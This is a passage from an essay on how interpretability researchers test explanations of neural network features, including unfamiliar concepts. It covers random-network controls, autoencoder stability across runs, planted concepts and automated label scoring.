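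The philosopher Stathis Psillos replies that these successes did not depend on heat being a fluid. The speed of sound, for example, depends on the fact that air warms when compressed quickly, which is true whatever heat is. This is a good reply, but it is much easier to see in hindsight which parts of a theory were responsible for its success. Explanations of networks have the same problem. Suppose researchers say that a structure encodes deception and predict that suppressing it will shorten the model's answers. If the answers do get shorter, the researchers have evidence that the structure affects them, but hardly any that it encodes deception. More tests help only if some of them would come out differently under a rival explanation.

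### Variables that a network found in videos

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, looked for new concepts in videos of moving systems, from pendulums to flames. Physicists describe such systems with *state variables*, quantities that together give a complete description without redundancy. For a swinging pendulum, the angle and its rate of change are enough. Their algorithm estimates how many state variables a system has and proposes candidates, without prior knowledge of the physics.

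*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) uses a similar procedure. One autoencoder compresses the images into a fairly long list of numbers. A statistical method then estimates how many independent quantities the list contains, and a second autoencoder compresses it to exactly that many. The estimate relies on how quickly a point gains neighbours as the radius around it grows. If the points vary in *d* independent ways, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^*d*, so a factor of 16 suggests four variables. As a check, the researchers repeated the estimate with lists of 64 and 8,192 numbers.

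Columbia University's 2022 announcement of the original work described a test on a double pendulum, which has four state variables (two angles and two angular velocities). The algorithm estimated the number of variables at 4.7. Two of the variables it proposed roughly matched the angles. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations, but found no good match.

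Agreement between methods can support a claim about how many variables a system has, just as it supported the value of Avogadro's number. It is less useful for deciding which variables are right. If *x* and *y* describe a system completely, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* do too, and they predict its future equally well. Two training runs could therefore find different variables without either being wrong. Before researchers treat an unfamiliar variable as a new concept, they need a reason to prefer it to the many combinations that would work equally well.

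### Protein features with no matching annotation

Features in protein models are more promising because biologists have many independent ways of studying proteins. *InterPLM* (2025), by Elana Simon and James Zou, found features that matched known biological concepts and others that matched no annotation. One feature fired on a known pattern of amino acids called the Nudix box. It also fired on a protein that lacked this annotation in the Swiss-Prot database, but another database, InterPro, confirmed that the pattern was there. This is good evidence for the feature because InterPro did not depend on the model. But biologists already had the concept, and only the Swiss-Prot annotation was missing.

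*SAE-RNA* (2025) treats matches between features and known RNA patterns as a check on its method. It considers only features that fire on at least ten different sequences, and flags for later study those that are consistent but match no known pattern. The matches are a reason to trust the method in general, but they provide little evidence for any particular unmatched feature.

In a broader test, *RumiFold* replaced some of the model's internal values with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still named the functions of 300 proteins. The model's score fell only from 0.781 to 0.774 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the dictionary as a whole preserves nearly everything the model needs for this task. The test doesn't show whether the 86% of features without labels contribute anything. Researchers could find out by rebuilding the values from the labelled features alone and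 measuring how far the score falls.

*RumiFold* leaves most features unlabelled, but in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), agents running GPT-5 wrote detailed descriptions for all 16,384 features of another protein model. The models differ, but the labelling methods probably explain much of the contrast. *RumiFold* labels a feature only if it matches an annotation well enough, whereas a language model will nearly always write a description when asked.

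Biologists could test an unlabelled feature without describing it. They could check whether the positions where it fires lie close together once the protein folds, whether evolution has preserved them, and whether mutations there do unusual damage in the laboratory. If these positions passed all three tests more often than matched random positions, the feature would probably track something real about proteins. Biologists would still have to intervene on the feature to show that the model uses it.

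### Finding the gap that a missing concept leaves

In *Concept frustration* (2026), Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues look for signs that a set of known concepts is incomplete. They imagine someone who thinks the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but a traveller who goes deep underground gets closer to both poles at once. The missing concept is depth, and without it the other two seem to behave inconsistently.

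To detect this in a network, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder and a model that must make its predictions through known concepts. They then compare directions, giving more weight to those that affect the predictions. Write *Z* for the similarity between two known concepts, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ for their similarities to an autoencoder feature. The three are *frustrated* if

sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁ × *S*₂)

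In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so *Z* is negative. Depth opposes both of them, so *S*₁ × *S*₂ is positive, which conflicts with the sign of *Z*. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest magnitude of *S*₁ × *S*₂ among the features that produce such a conflict. In simulations, the average score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, whereas a version that left out the effect on predictions did not distinguish them.

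Parisini and colleagues also tested the method on real data. In one task, a model had to detect sarcastic headlines using only positive and negative sentiment. These two tend to oppose each other, but both increase with the intensity of the sentiment, a concept the researchers had left out. In the other, a model had to tell gulls from terns without a concept for wing pattern. Adding the missing concept lowered the score in both tasks, though the drops were only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049 each time).

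The idea is attractive because it uses a foreign concept's effect on familiar ones as evidence for it, so nobody has to recognise the concept. But people already had the concepts in these tests, and the researchers chose sets of three that they knew had conflicting signs. Conflicting signs are also not a real contradiction, and they can occur when no concept is missing. In a fixed budget, for example, the shares for rent, food and everything else can all be negatively correlated with one another. The score also uses the most conflicting feature, so adding features to the dictionary can raise it but never lower it. Researchers would therefore need to compare it with the score from a random dictionary of the same size.

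Even a real gap between theory and observation doesn't show what explains it. Astronomers correctly inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. They also inferred a planet called Vulcan from irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but it doesn't exist. Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

### Whether anyone had to hold the concept

The main difference between the historical cases and a foreign concept is that scientists ended up holding the concepts they validated. Physicists now understand temperature and molecules far better than Regnault and Perrin did.

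Comparing the results did not require this understanding. A clerk who knew nothing about heat could have seen that Regnault's air thermometers agreed and his mercury ones didn't. They could also have checked Perrin's list of numbers or noticed that Wood's trick made no difference to the readings.

Designing the tests often did depend on understanding the concept. Perrin could treat the blueness of the sky and the drift of resin grains as measurements of the same number only because theories connected both to molecules. Someone without the concept of a molecule would have had no reason to compare them. But a partial and partly false understanding was enough. Perrin, for example, wrongly treated molecules as hard spheres. The experimenters Hacking describes likewise needed to know only a few truths about electrons to manipulate them.

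If nobody has even a partial understanding of a foreign concept, researchers are mostly limited to tests that require no theory of it, such as retraining their tools, comparing different models and intervening on a structure without knowing what it encodes. These tests are more like Regnault's comparability than Perrin's convergence, and their results could all agree and still be wrong about what the structure encodes. An AI system that held the concept might suggest better tests. It might predict that a structure's activity on legal exceptions and on surprising chords should follow the same formula. People could check the numbers without understanding the derivation, though they might struggle to tell whether a rival concept would have predicted the same thing.

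We can learn little from history about how well this would work for concepts that people can never learn, because the record of successful science contains only concepts that people did learn.

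## Whether the tests reject false and rival explanations

Passing a test is no evidence for an explanation if the test accepts false explanations as readily as true ones. People may notice when an explanation of a familiar concept is wrong, for example if a feature labelled "bridges" keeps firing on recipes, but only tests can catch a wrong explanation of a concept that no human holds. Some tests accept bad explanations. Unrestricted alignment maps pass on untrained networks, simulators do well with explanations that only leak the class names, and a natural language autoencoder can rebuild activations from descriptions that are almost entirely false.

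### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

1. They tried every *circuit*, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to output, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its units as logic gates that fitted the units' values. There were 536 readings per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.
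2. They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that passed every interchange test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The second result is more troubling for causal intervention. A network can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first". These use different intermediate concepts, and a perfect interchange score may not show which the network uses.

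The figure of 45,543 probably exaggerates the problem, since two circuits that differ by one redundant connection count as separate explanations. But the median number of explanations grew quickly as the hidden layers went from two units to five, rising from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one match in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, so a large model that does many things may have fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

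*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, gives a simple example of how rival explanations arise. A network copies its input *X* into two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher removes *B*, the output is still correct, so the explanation "*A* does it" passes the test. "*B* does it" passes for the same reason, and "both do it" passes too. Preferring the smaller explanation still leaves a tie between *A* and *B*, which no general preference for simplicity can break because the two units are exactly alike.

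A different intervention distinguishes the rival explanations. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the output becomes 1, which "*B* does it" fails to predict. Setting *B* to 1 refutes "*A* does it" in the same way, leaving only "both do it". The researcher can run these tests without knowing what *X* means, but finding the interventions that distinguish rival explanations in a large network is an open problem.

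### The dead salmon

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity apparently predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

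Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the salmon result. Harder cases in interpretability survive this correction because the effect is far larger than chance, yet no larger than in a network with random weights. A random network scrambles the information in its input without destroying it, so a probe can still read much of it from the activations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allowed, and how they measured error. They would report the remaining error, the uncertainty, and any rival explanations that fit equally well. They would also run the same method on *B* randomised copies of the network and calculate

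*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

The paper tries this on probes, using 100 randomised copies of the model each time. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. For the latitude and longitude of named places, the later layers of a small Pythia model clearly beat copies that kept the original word embeddings but had random layers after them. So the control rejects some findings but not others, as a useful test should.

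If a trained network scores no higher than random networks, it may still contain the information, because the words may have contained it from the start. A higher score shows that training affected the result, but it doesn't prove that an explanation is right, because two rival explanations of the same trained network can both score higher than they would on random networks.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

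The recognition test does badly against this control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to ones trained on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, features from the random and trained models scored similarly on the test, which was automated. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

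In one sense these scores aren't wrong. A random network still gives the word "lion" a consistent pattern of activity, so a feature that fires on "lion" does track that word. But this doesn't mean the network has learned the concept. Heap and colleagues found that the number of different tokens a feature responds to better separates trained models from random ones. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models they mostly responded to one or a few.

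They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. They note that earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of chess-playing models found clear gaps between trained and random networks. In their own results, the gap was larger for small models.

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started each feature in a random direction and let it move only slightly during training. On the language models they tested, these near-random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to identify something like the topic of a news story. On a causal test, which involves changing one fact (making the model place Paris in Japan) without disturbing others (people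 in Paris still speak French), they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

These decoys are less random than they sound, because they could still learn a lot. Each direction could turn until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. A direction that began at right angles to a real feature could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

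Decoys with fixed directions are a fairer test, and they did worse on some measures. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary autoencoder, and scored about 0.6 on the editing test. But they could match ordinary autoencoders at identifying topics and similar categories, and in one comparison both scored 0.70. Any familiar category will probably line up with one of the 73,728 features by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests and not as a verdict on autoencoders, which seems right.

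### Agreement across training runs

If a feature belongs to the network and not to the tool, it should reappear when someone retrains the tool from a different random start. This check needs no description of the feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that it rejects random networks that the recognition test doesn't reject. In a GPT-2 with random weights, features mostly did not reappear from run to run, but their descriptions could still score highly on the recognition test.

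But many features of trained networks fail the check too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random initialization. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. For a small Pythia model, the overlap was 42%, and across nine runs about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of the unshared features had good descriptions, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in another run was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

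The share of features that match across runs depends heavily on dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that, in autoencoders for Gemini, 91.8% of features matched with a dictionary of 512, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The share also depends on how a match is defined. Paulo and Belrose count a match only if the direction that detects a feature and the direction that writes it both match, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the direction that writes it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses both a loose count and a strict one, which makes results easier to compare.

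Gerasimov and colleagues offer the best reply to the low figures. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half the features reappeared in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none. The features in that unstable tenth mattered less. They fire less often than the stable ones, so the researchers deleted four times as many of them. This still did much less damage to the reconstructions and the model's predictions than deleting the stable features did.

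The individual unstable features changed between runs, but together they filled much the same region of the space, as if each run had described that region using different axes. To test whether this could happen to real features, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 came back only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 came back almost every time. A real foreign concept could therefore fail the check for a single feature, so researchers should also check whether the region around it reappears across runs.

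Passing isn't conclusive either, because a tool can produce an inferior description very consistently. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were worse than those of a newer type with a similar number of active features.

### Planting a concept

Planting an artificial concept in a network, which could test an AI checker, could also test every other criterion. The concept should be arbitrary, so that nobody recognises it. For instance, a team could train a small language model on text in which the choice between "big" and "large" depends on an odd rule about the lengths of the preceding words. The team knows the rule, but a judge who saw only the texts would probably find no pattern. The team would then give each criterion the true explanation together with some decoys:

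- a random direction;
- a property that goes along with the rule in the text but that the model doesn't use;
- a neighbouring rule that gives the same answer in 95% of cases.

How often a criterion accepts decoys matters as much as how often it accepts real concepts. Suppose it accepts 90% of real concepts and 20% of decoys, and one candidate in 20 is real. Out of 1,000 candidates, it will accept 45 real concepts and 190 decoys, so fewer than a fifth of those it accepts will be real.

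Parts of this test have been run. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder a dictionary with exactly one entry per direction. When all the directions were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, the best type recovered 43% and the rest 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction was therefore a poor sign that an autoencoder had found the right concepts, and a rare foreign concept would be especially easy to miss. The experiment can't test causal criteria, because no network uses the concepts in these data.

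Researchers can check whether a test rejects false explanations by applying it to a system whose correct explanation is already known. Tracr provides such systems by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* includes a Tracr transformer among its ten systems, along with a gas, a predator-prey model and a 1970s microprocessor. Each system has an accepted explanation and some deliberately broken ones. Of the more than 30 metrics compared, only causal ones reliably distinguished the accepted explanations from the broken ones. Metrics of fit did not, even those that also penalise complexity, so relying on description length alone is risky.

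Six further experiments used errors that only the right intervention can reveal. Interchange accuracy caught two. The study's own metric, the *causal abstraction error*, caught all six. It includes a step in which researchers disturb the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that nothing changes. Without this step, the metric missed two of the errors. Researchers can do this step without knowing what any part means.

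The study also measured how many interventions it takes to catch an error. The compiled transformer ranked a list of numbers by size, and a false explanation got the ranking wrong only if the smallest number came first. That happens less often in longer lists, so the number of interventions needed rose in proportion to the list's length, regardless of the transformer's internal complexity. If an explanation fails on one input in a million, a tester would need about three million random trials to have a 95% chance of catching the error.

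The researchers supplied the correct alignment map in this study, whereas a team studying a foreign concept would have to find one. Compiled networks are also tidier than trained ones. Training a network on an arbitrary rule would be more realistic, but the team would then know only what the network does, not how it does it or whether it stores a second copy of the concept elsewhere. None of these studies uses simulators, human learners, written descriptions and interventions on the same planted concept with the same decoys. Until someone does, there is little basis for comparing the value of a pass on one test with that of a pass on another.

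### Whether one explanation has to win

A pragmatist would say that it's fine for several explanations to pass the tests, as long as people can use each one to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute in which critics of distributed alignment search argued that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways. Defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still served their purpose of allowing prediction and manipulation.

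A realist thinks the network computes its answer in a particular way and wants further constraints that pick out the right explanation. Preferring simpler explanations, the obvious constraint, didn't single one out in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria at once. They also doubt that there is always a unique explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions.

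The choice between rivals of that kind hardly matters, because anyone can translate one into the other. It matters when the rivals' predictions have matched on every test so far but differ for something that somebody plans to do. In the network with two copies, "*A* does it" predicts every ordinary output. But if a team deleted *A* to stop the behaviour, it would continue through *B*. If they had tested only the explanation and not the deletion, they might wrongly believe they had removed something dangerous.

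The choice also matters if the claim is about what the concept is. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes cannot separate them. Someone who has both concepts can separate them by writing a cheerful text about funerals. With a foreign concept, nobody knows which things to vary separately, so several accounts of it may remain possible for a long time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the remaining accounts in such cases instead of choosing one arbitrarily. A pragmatist can use that list to see where predictions might fail, and a realist can use it to choose the next experiment.

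## Where human familiarity enters each test

A test can reject every decoy and still favour concepts that people already have. A grader might correctly reject every false label but be unable to accept a true one for a distinction she can't draw. Some of the proposed replacements for the recognition test reintroduce recognition indirectly.

### Purpose, operation and standard

People take part in every interpretability test. A person may set the test's purpose, operate the instrument, or be the standard by which an explanation passes. The test depends on people recognising the concept only when a person is the standard, or when a language model is the standard because its judgements match people's. Wine testing has the same distinction. Somebody has to decide that alcohol content matters and somebody has to read the instrument, but their taste in wine doesn't affect the measurement, whereas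 in a tasting competition the judges' taste decides the result.

A test's verdict depends on someone's understanding of the words if replacing every human word in the procedure with an arbitrary code would change that verdict. For example, "bridge" would become "K41" in the explanation, the class names and any text that a judge reads, and nobody would have a key to the codes. The network would still receive ordinary text, because changing its input would change its behaviour.

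A verdict can also stay the same after this recoding because the explanation never affected it. One control is to swap in an explanation that belongs to a different structure. A good test of a foreign concept should give the same verdict when the right explanation is recoded, but a different verdict when it is replaced with the wrong one.

### How automated label scoring works

Automated label scoring, the usual form of the recognition test, depends on familiar words. It goes back to OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf report that the activity predicted from the label correlated with the real activity at 0.8 or more for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons. OpenAI suggested that some neurons might represent concepts that "humans don't understand or have words for".

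Researchers now use three main versions:

- In *simulation*, the judge reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token.
- In *detection*, the judge reads the label and a passage, and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it.
- In *fuzzing*, the passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

One common score for the yes-or-no versions is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of active passages the judge accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects. A judge who accepts 90% of the active passages and rejects 80% of the inactive ones scores 0.85, and guessing scores 0.5. The same feature can score well on one version and poorly on another. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature with a fuzzing score of 0.9 and a detection score of 0.43.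 The judge agreed that the marked tokens fitted the label, but missed them when nothing was marked.

A judge given the label "K41" can only guess what it means. Rewording a label should matter much less. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently features kept their scores when the wording changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, simulation and detection scored between 0.82 and 0.93, and fuzzing scored about 0.25. So simulation and detection mostly respond to a label's meaning, which makes them better tests of labels than fuzzing but useless when the label is a code like "K41".

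Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in fuzzing tests, the program behind one large public collection of scores marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that ignored the label and only counted marks, given the number the program puts in inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. A high fuzzing score on such data is therefore poor evidence for the label, although Chen didn't find that the judges were counting marks or that published rankings are wrong.

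Chen also ran the control with swapped explanations. On ordinary passages without these clues, a judge's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activity when it had the right label, and at 0.013 when it had another feature's label. The right label helped, but the judge had to understand it, so a correct label for a foreign concept would probably do no better than a wrong one.

### What a low score means

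A low score may mean that the feature encodes no concept, that the label is bad, or that the concept has no name. It may also be due to chance in sampling. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59% of the variation in simulation scores on a small Pythia model to the random draw of examples, and less than 7% to the type of autoencoder. The ten best features in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in the next.

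Bad labels are common. In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates even among the labels GPT-4 was most confident in. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Its published label was "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that label did not activate it.

Comparing several scores can show what is wrong with a label. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a label that is too broad does badly when a model writes new texts from it, because many of them fail to activate the feature. A label that is too narrow does badly at sorting existing texts, because it misses some of the active ones. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores:

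- *Clarity* is high if texts written from the label activate the feature.
- *Responsiveness* is high if natural texts that contain the concept activate the feature more than texts that don't.
- *Purity* is high if little else activates it strongly.
- *Faithfulness* is high if changing the feature makes the model write more about the concept.

One of their features fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because most sentences about belts don't contain the expression. This pattern suggests that the feature is good but poorly labeled.

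None of these scores can distinguish a feature that tracks an unnamed concept from one that tracks no concept. Low purity normally means that a feature responds to several unrelated things, but texts that share an unfamiliar concept would also look unrelated to the judge. A label that lists kinds of text, such as "deceptive promises, deceptive cadences and late branches in programs", could score well on those three kinds while missing what the model detects in all of them, and it would fail on a fourth kind.

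A label can also score highly when its feature represents a concept unfamiliar to people. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's examples, without using a label. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts. People compared a sample of the texts that didn't activate the feature with the original examples and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable", versus 83% for texts that did activate it.

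Tian and colleagues treat this as a fault in the features, and it often will be. For example, a mathematics feature may fail to fire whenever a more specific algebra feature fires. But a feature that made a finer distinction than people can perceive would produce the same result, and it would already have a familiar name and an excellent score.

### Fluent names and the Atlas study

Because language models will label almost anything, a name is no evidence that people would recognise the pattern behind it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tested this on Atlas, the library of concepts used to train Steerling-8B. They built the library in three steps:

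1. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags.
2. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. A language model rated how well each group hung together, and about 17,000 groups failed.
3. A language model named the remaining groups. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts.

Madsen and colleagues warn that tags may be grouped for superficial reasons, such as shared words. A model can still give the group a plausible name, and a second model may approve it, even though no person would recognise a concept in the group.

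They therefore asked nine people to look at the evidence for 100 concepts without seeing the names. The evidence was a list of words that are unusually common in passages with the concept, ranked by

lift(*w*, *c*) = *P*(*w* | *c*) / *P*(*w*)

where *P*(*w* | *c*) is how often the word *w* appears in passages with concept *c*, and *P*(*w*) is how often it appears overall. A word that is 200 times as common in those passages as elsewhere has a lift of 200. In 55% of the 303 responses, people judged that the list formed a recognisable concept. They called 27% borderline and 17% noise.

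Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Name | Average fit (1–5) |
| --- | --- |
| Written by the language model | 3.98 |
| Written by another person | 3.50 |
| Belongs to a different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Belongs to a different concept in a nearby subject | 2.08 |

Madsen and colleagues reasonably conclude that Atlas does more than put fluent names on arbitrary groups. Even the lists that people called noise don't prove the names wrong, because the model named the groups from their tags, not from these lists.

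This is less reassuring about features inside a network. Every Atlas concept began as words that a language model wrote about a text, so a distinction that nobody can put into words was unlikely to get in. Features don't begin as words, so one could more easily be given a fluent name that matches nothing people would recognise. People were the right standard in this study because the library was meant for them to use.

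### Choosing what to measure

Causal tests do much better under recoding. If researchers swap a variable's value between two runs, the network gives the same output whatever they call the variable. But people still choose which outcome to measure, and that choice can make the test depend on recognizing the concept again. To measure faithfulness, Puri and colleagues change a feature, let the model continue some random texts, and have a language model rate how strongly the labelled concept appears. No rater could do this if the label were "K41". If they had instead measured the change in the probability of each possible next token, recoding the label would not have affected the result.

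Measuring only familiar outcomes also makes it harder to tell rival explanations apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that removing questions from a test can never reduce the number of explanations that answer all the remaining questions perfectly. If a team measures only refusal and sentiment, two explanations that differ only in some unnamed effect will score the same. The paper even allows researchers to choose questions that favour their own theory, if they report the choice.

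The choice of alignment maps matters in a similar way, since a kind of map that suits familiar concepts might fail a foreign one.

Completeness scores and compact proofs still work after recoding because programs calculate them. Simulatability tests still work only if the simulator doesn't rely on the meanings of words. Hiding the class names from simulators was a partial recoding, and it showed how much the names had helped them.

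### Whether features must make sense separately

A description's length in bits also survives recoding, as long as researchers count it in the network's own components and not in English. But Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement that they call *independent additivity*. If an activation is a sum of features *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the explanation *e* of the whole should be roughly the sum of the explanations of the parts:

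*e*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …) ≈ *e*(*z*₁) + *e*(*z*₂) + …

Their example is "the big blue bouncy ball", where a reader can understand what each word adds without the others. They defend the requirement partly on the grounds that human working memory is limited. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could keep track of how they all interact.

A program could check whether an explanation is additive without understanding any of it, so recoding the explanation wouldn't change the result. But the reason for requiring additivity is partly about people. The requirement could exclude a shorter description in which one feature changes what another means, even if the network worked that way.

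The restriction is milder than it sounds, because Ayonrinde and colleagues allow several closely related directions to count as one feature. They also give a reason for additivity that doesn't depend on memory, which is that it lets researchers predict the effect of changing one feature without checking the others. And people don't always need additivity. For example, everyone understands "fake gun," although its meaning is not the sum of its parts, since a fake gun isn't a gun.

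### Learners and AI judges

Recoding words is less useful for examining tests that teach the concept to a learner. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned from chess positions, which had no names to replace, but what they could learn still depended heavily on what they already knew. Changing the learner is a better check. If one learner fails and another succeeds, the failure was no reason to reject the concept. A human learner's success is still useful evidence, so familiarity becomes the standard only when researchers reject a concept because a human failed to learn it.

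The filters applied before the lessons can have the same effect. In the AlphaZero study, the filter that used a student network favoured concepts close to what the student already represented, while the novelty filter favoured concepts further from human play. Testing the remaining concepts on people will then tend to pick out those just beyond current human play and make stranger ones look like failures.

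Human familiarity can still enter a test that uses an AI judge, because researchers often choose judges for their agreement with people. Scores from the main judge that Paulo and Belrose used had a correlation of 0.84 with people's scores. That agreement supports using the judge in place of a person, but it gives little reason to expect the judge to accept a concept that people lack.

A natural language autoencoder's reconstruction score can stay high after the descriptions are recoded, if the reconstructor learns the code, but the score doesn't test whether a description is true. Researchers can have another model grade the truth of the descriptions, but that model has to understand the sentences, so it can't grade them once they are recoded. It also learned from human text, so its grades favour what sounds true to a reader of human text.

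### The selection effect

Even with an unbiased test, researchers can evaluate only the candidates they have found. They need labelled examples to train a probe, and examples that differ in a chosen property to find a direction by contrast. This reliance on human labels and choices is one source of the bias towards familiar concepts that Pierucci and colleagues describe.

This bias can be strong. Suppose a dictionary has 6,000 features for familiar concepts and 4,000 for foreign ones. A labelling method finds a passing label for half of the familiar features and, by mistake, for 1% of the foreign ones. It labels 3,040 features, nearly 99% of them familiar. The labelled set would look almost the same if the dictionary had no foreign features.

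Human labels can also affect how researchers interpret a lower score. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match features of image models to concepts that people have annotated, then compare pairs of images that differ in one attribute to see whether the matching feature responds. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse, which they take as a loss of interpretability. That is correct by their definition, but larger dictionaries would also do worse if they divided the images by distinctions missing from the annotators' list.

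Sensible filters can remove most of a dictionary's features before anyone scores them. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million. They kept the 2,061 that fired often enough to supply 15 examples and still fired when each example was cut to the ten tokens on either side of the activating token. About 65% of these had label scores of at least 0.9, which is only 13% of the original sample. The filtering also removed features that depend on more distant words, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour simpler features.

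Dropping features after scoring them has a similar effect. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method finds many low-scoring "non-literal" features, whose meaning doesn't show in the tokens, and that the method has the best average score once some of them are left out. The omitted features could be the ones that someone looking for foreign concepts would want to keep. Researchers could reduce the problem by reporting how many features they discarded at each stage and running tests without labels on a random sample of them.

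### When a human limit is a requirement

Many researchers would reply that human limits belong in these tests because explanations are for people who have to act on them. An engineer who must decide tonight whether to take a model offline can't use an explanation that would take her a year to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, and recommends choosing kinds of explanation with that limit in mind. A correct explanation with more parts than people can simulate may give nobody any insight.

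People have to be the standard for some claims, such as those about human concepts that Ronge and colleagues discuss. If a team says that a feature *is* deception as people understand it, the right test is to compare the feature with human judgements of deception.

Familiarity also helps when conditions change. Someone who knows only that the model refuses when structure 907 is active can monitor that structure, but can't easily guess what will activate it in new situations. If they correctly understand it as a response to danger, they can sensibly guess whether a new kind of danger will activate it. But if structure 907 only resembles a response to danger, the familiar label will make them confident in the cases where it misleads them.

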